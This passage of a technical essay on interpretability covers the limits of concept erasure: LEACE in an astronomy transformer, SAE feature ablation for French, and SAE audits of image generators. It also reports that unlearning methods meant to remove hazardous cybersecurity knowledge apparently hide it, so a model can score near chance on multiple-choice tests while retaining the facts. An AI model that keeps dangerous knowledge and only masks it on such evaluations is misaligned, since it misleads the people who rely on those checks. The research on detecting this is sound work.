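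When researchers subtract a vector v from the residual stream at one layer, later sublayers compute their outputs from the edited stream and add different vectors than they did before. Later activations therefore don't simply equal their old values minus v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note by the computer scientist John Hewitt, attributes most of the change to the MLPs and to the normalisation steps that rescale activations between sublayers. Attention to other positions adds to it. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the concept is still missing in later layers.

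### The size of a galaxy

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) made this measurement in AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical observations. Its residual stream is the same kind as a language model's. They used AION-1 to estimate a galaxy's redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the galaxy's light. The input was nine numbers, mostly brightness measurements, and an image divided into 576 tokens.

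They erased the concept of the galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small circle at its centre. They fitted LEACE to the output of the first of the model's 12 layers and applied it at every token. The table gives R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe can predict, for new linear probes.

| Point in the model | Extent, unedited | Extent, LEACE | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, LEACE |
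|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1, where the edit acts | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| Output of block 2 | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.836 | 0.817 |
| Output of block 6 | 0.934 | 0.918 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

A single attention sublayer restored almost everything the edit had removed. The edit was applied at every position, so the sublayer could not have copied the information from unedited positions.

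The most likely explanation is the guarantee's limited scope. Zhang and colleagues fitted LEACE to the average activation over all of a galaxy's tokens, and they point out that its guarantee does not cover individual tokens. Suppose that after the edit, some coordinate is +1 at the edge of a large galaxy and −1 at its centre, and the reverse for a small galaxy. The average is zero for both, but an attention head that weights the edge by 0.8 and the centre by 0.2 produces 0.6 for the large galaxy and −0.6 for the small one.

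Fitting LEACE to the individual tokens would not solve this. If all tokens of a galaxy have the same label and every galaxy has the same number of tokens, the covariance between activation and label is the same for the tokens as for the averages. In the example, both are zero. The same problem can arise in a language model when researchers give every token of a biography the same gender label, because attention can pick out particular words. Zhang and colleagues did not establish whether AION-1 recomputed the old representation of extent or formed a different one.

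The edit did have a lasting effect on redshift. Immediately after block 2's attention, redshift was almost as readable as in the unedited model, but the gap grew to 0.054 by the end of the encoder. A control map fitted to shuffled labels reduced readability by only 0.011. The later blocks may need extent in its original form, or the edit may have pushed activations outside their usual range. The control deleted the same number of directions but may have changed the activations less.

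Other evidence from the study shows that the model uses extent. When the researchers replaced each image with a small blob of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556, below the 0.869 of a version without images. Yet switching off the attention head that encoded extent best changed R² by less than 0.002. The other 11 heads in the block together still predicted extent with an R² of 0.771, about the same as that head alone. The head ablation by itself might therefore have suggested that the model ignores a galaxy's size.

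### What erasing at every layer changes

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* used for part of speech, deletes the linear signal again before each layer. In AION-1, a second map after block 2's attention could have removed most of what had returned. Because the signal can return this quickly, there should be a map before every sublayer. If the maps act only at the start of each block, the block's MLP can use a concept that its attention has just restored.

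A single projection built into all the weights keeps one direction empty throughout the model. This may not remove the concept, because a later layer can still write it along another direction.

After scrubbing, a model can still use the concept through nonlinear computation. The two neurons in the earlier example can detect gender even when the activations have equal means, and the same MLP can use the result to change the next-token prediction before any linear edit can delete it. Repeated edits also do more damage, as the large losses in the part-of-speech experiment showed, and the final loss does not show which layer had been using the concept.

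Ablating features at every layer requires an SAE and a list of features for each layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists 11 French-specific features in the MLPs of seven layers of Llama 3.2 1B. One in layer 5 promotes "France" and "Quebec", and one in layer 13 promotes the articles "le", "la" and "les". Another, in layer 8, promotes "Bowling" and other tokens with no obvious connection to French. Ablating any one of these features leaves ten others that may still affect whether the model writes French.

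In image generators, a removed concept can also return through the text prompt, which feeds into the network at many points. *ESSI* acknowledges that its probe checks only the edited block and that later blocks or the prompt can restore the concept. It therefore also tests whether the concept appears in the finished images.

### Writing French and understanding it

A model can stop expressing a concept that it still represents, so its output alone can't show that the concept has been removed. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French-specific SAE feature in Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, suppressed the model's ability to write French. The model could still understand French, and its general reasoning, measured with MMLU, was intact.

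The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. This is well supported for the French feature, since a model that had lost French could not understand it, but it is less clear whether the conclusion holds for SAE features in general. "French" can mean the language of the text being read, the language of the next word, or knowledge of the vocabulary, and the chosen feature may represent only the language of the next word. Ablating features that are active while the model reads French might also damage comprehension.

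The edit is effective and selective for a developer who wants replies only in English, but it is far from complete for a researcher who wants to know whether the model needs its representation of French to answer a question.

No choice of features can reach information in the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which studies how models choose an output language, says that this limits what any analysis of SAE features can establish. It measures the limit by fidelity:

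fidelity = 1 − (length of the error) / (length of the activation)

If the SAE's error is one-fifth as long as the activation, fidelity is 0.8, but the error is only 4% of the activation's squared length. An SAE that appears to capture 96% of an activation can therefore leave a sizeable part of it untouched. In June 2026, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* reported the recovery of suppressed behaviour while the chosen SAE features stayed clamped.

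### Hidden and removed knowledge

Factual knowledge raises the same problem. To answer a question correctly, a model must have the fact and use it, so an edit can lower its test score by interfering with either.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

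A Chinese news account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, which asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers also compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

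These methods train new weights rather than ablating features or applying projections, so the counts don't measure how much knowledge ablation or projection leaves behind. But the weakness of the test matters for both. Farrell and colleagues and most later work on clamping SAE features also used multiple-choice accuracy to judge removal, and that accuracy can fall without any loss of knowledge, as RMU's bias towards option A showed. Ranking the answer texts by probability would be an easy additional check.

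There is also reason to expect a small edit to leave facts in place. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to that fact. If several of these neurons contribute to an answer, suppressing one may change the model's choice on a difficult question while the others still support the right answer.

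*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) proposes a stricter test. Suppose an edit should have removed the birth years of 100 unrelated people. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on 50 of those birth years and tests it on the other 50. The fine-tuning can teach the model to answer such questions again, but it cannot supply the other birth years. If accuracy on those rises, the edit had left the information in the model. When Deeb and Roger ran such a test on unlearned models, accuracy on the held-out facts recovered to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元.

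This test requires the facts to be independent. If a held-out fact follows from one in the fine-tuning data, a correct answer may be a new inference rather than retained knowledge. To test a feature ablation or a projection this way, the evaluator would also have to keep the edit active during fine-tuning, because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

### SAEs as auditors of image models

Some researchers use SAEs to check erasures made by other methods. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers after unlearning. It moves the SAE features for the forgotten class back towards their values in the original model and checks whether the classifier recognises the class again. The usual alternative, comparing the edited model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, is impractical for large models.

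Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure*, developed an audit for image generators and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a concept such as "cat", it works as follows:

1. Confirm that the original model draws cats when asked and that the edited model does not.
2. Train SAEs on the original model's activations and use them to compare both models on matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene.
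3. Choose 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model and respond less in the edited one.
4. Add those features' directions to the edited model's activations while it draws new scenes, in proportion to how strongly each responded in the original model.
5. Use an image detector to count how often the concept appears, and compare this with adding random features.

A concept counted as recovered if the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Across six erasure methods and 13 concepts, 67 combinations were suitable for testing, and the concept was recovered in 40 of them. Everyday objects, such as cats and bicycles, were recovered in 21 of 23 combinations, compared with 5 of 19 for artistic styles.

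The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations, and counted any combination that passed under either. Results from the test scenes had also influenced the design, so they ran a new test on cats with the method fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, which is below their own threshold, and in none when they added random features. In a separate sample, human judges found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, against 1 of 20 for the control. With a newer image generator and a breed of dog, the detector counts were 11 and 8 out of 48.

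A recovery is also hard to interpret, because the added direction comes from the original model and can make the edited model draw the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. If cats return, the edited model might have kept its knowledge of cats and needed the direction only to activate it, or the auditor might have supplied the missing information. Shi and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible and say that the amount of information left after erasure "remains unresolved". Running the audit on a model that had never seen a cat would help to distinguish the two explanations, but this again requires training from scratch.

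A failed attempt to recover a concept also proves little, because another direction or strength might succeed. In a comparison of equally large edits, adding the plain difference of mean activations brought back artistic styles in 37% of images and objects in 20%, while adding the SAE features brought back styles in 24% and objects in 68%. An auditor who tried only one kind of direction would miss some concepts that the other can bring back.

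### Does a direction have one meaning?

Projection, feature ablation and these audits all treat a direction as representing one concept, and usually treat a larger value along it as more of that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against assuming either. In one experiment, a single steering vector produced four different behaviours in a language model when added at four different strengths. In another, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

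An ordinary MLP can respond to a direction in this way. If ReLU(x) means x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, three neurons can compute

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

The combined output of the first three neurons is 0.5 when x is 1.5, and zero when x is below 1 or above 2. Three more neurons could respond only to values around 3.5. If the first group makes the model's reply negative in tone and the second makes it formal, then lowering x from 3.5 to 1.5 changes the reply from formal to negative rather than making it gradually less formal.

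This matters for feature ablation because the encoder measures feature strength imperfectly. If a feature's true strength is 3.5 and the encoder measures it as 2, ablation leaves 1.5, which may not act like a weaker version of the concept. Partial suppression and large negative clamps carry the same risk. Hewitt's second experiment also implies that testing features one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating them together.

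An orthogonal projection leaves no partial remainder along the deleted direction. But if later layers respond to several ranges of values along that direction, deleting it removes all of those behaviours. Setting the coordinate to its average can instead produce a value that neither group normally has. For example, if women are at 3 and men are at 0, and the groups are equal in size, everyone moves to 1.5. These problems don't affect LEACE's theorem, but they make a failed linear probe weaker evidence that the model can no longer use the concept.

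Defenders of linear methods can object that Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, and that a model might never produce them on ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences of means more natural, particularly since optimised vectors often steer better. Hewitt says anyone who relies on the distinction should define it formally.

That definition has at least a practical version for removal. An ablation or a projection only takes away variation already in the activations, whereas steering can add values that no text would produce. A researcher could measure whether ordinary activations along Hewitt's vector reach the four strengths. If they do not, the experiment resembles the dormant pathways described earlier, in which an intervention triggers a response that the model does not normally use. The experiment would then be a stronger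 warning about large clamps than about projecting out gender.

Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. The results count against the strong claim that every concept has a linear representation, but removing gender requires only that gender has one in the model and layer being edited. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues that real networks seem close enough to linear for researchers to make use of it, and Hewitt grants in an earlier note that additive edits often work. Ma and colleagues found that the effects of removing SAE features are roughly additive, which also supports this view.

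That is good evidence for the features, strengths and outputs they tested, but it doesn't justify the same assumption for a new concept or a much larger edit. Hewitt advises researchers to expect a network to process any intervention in complex ways and to rely on strong evaluations. For a removal experiment, that means testing the whole set of features or directions together, at the strength the edit will use.
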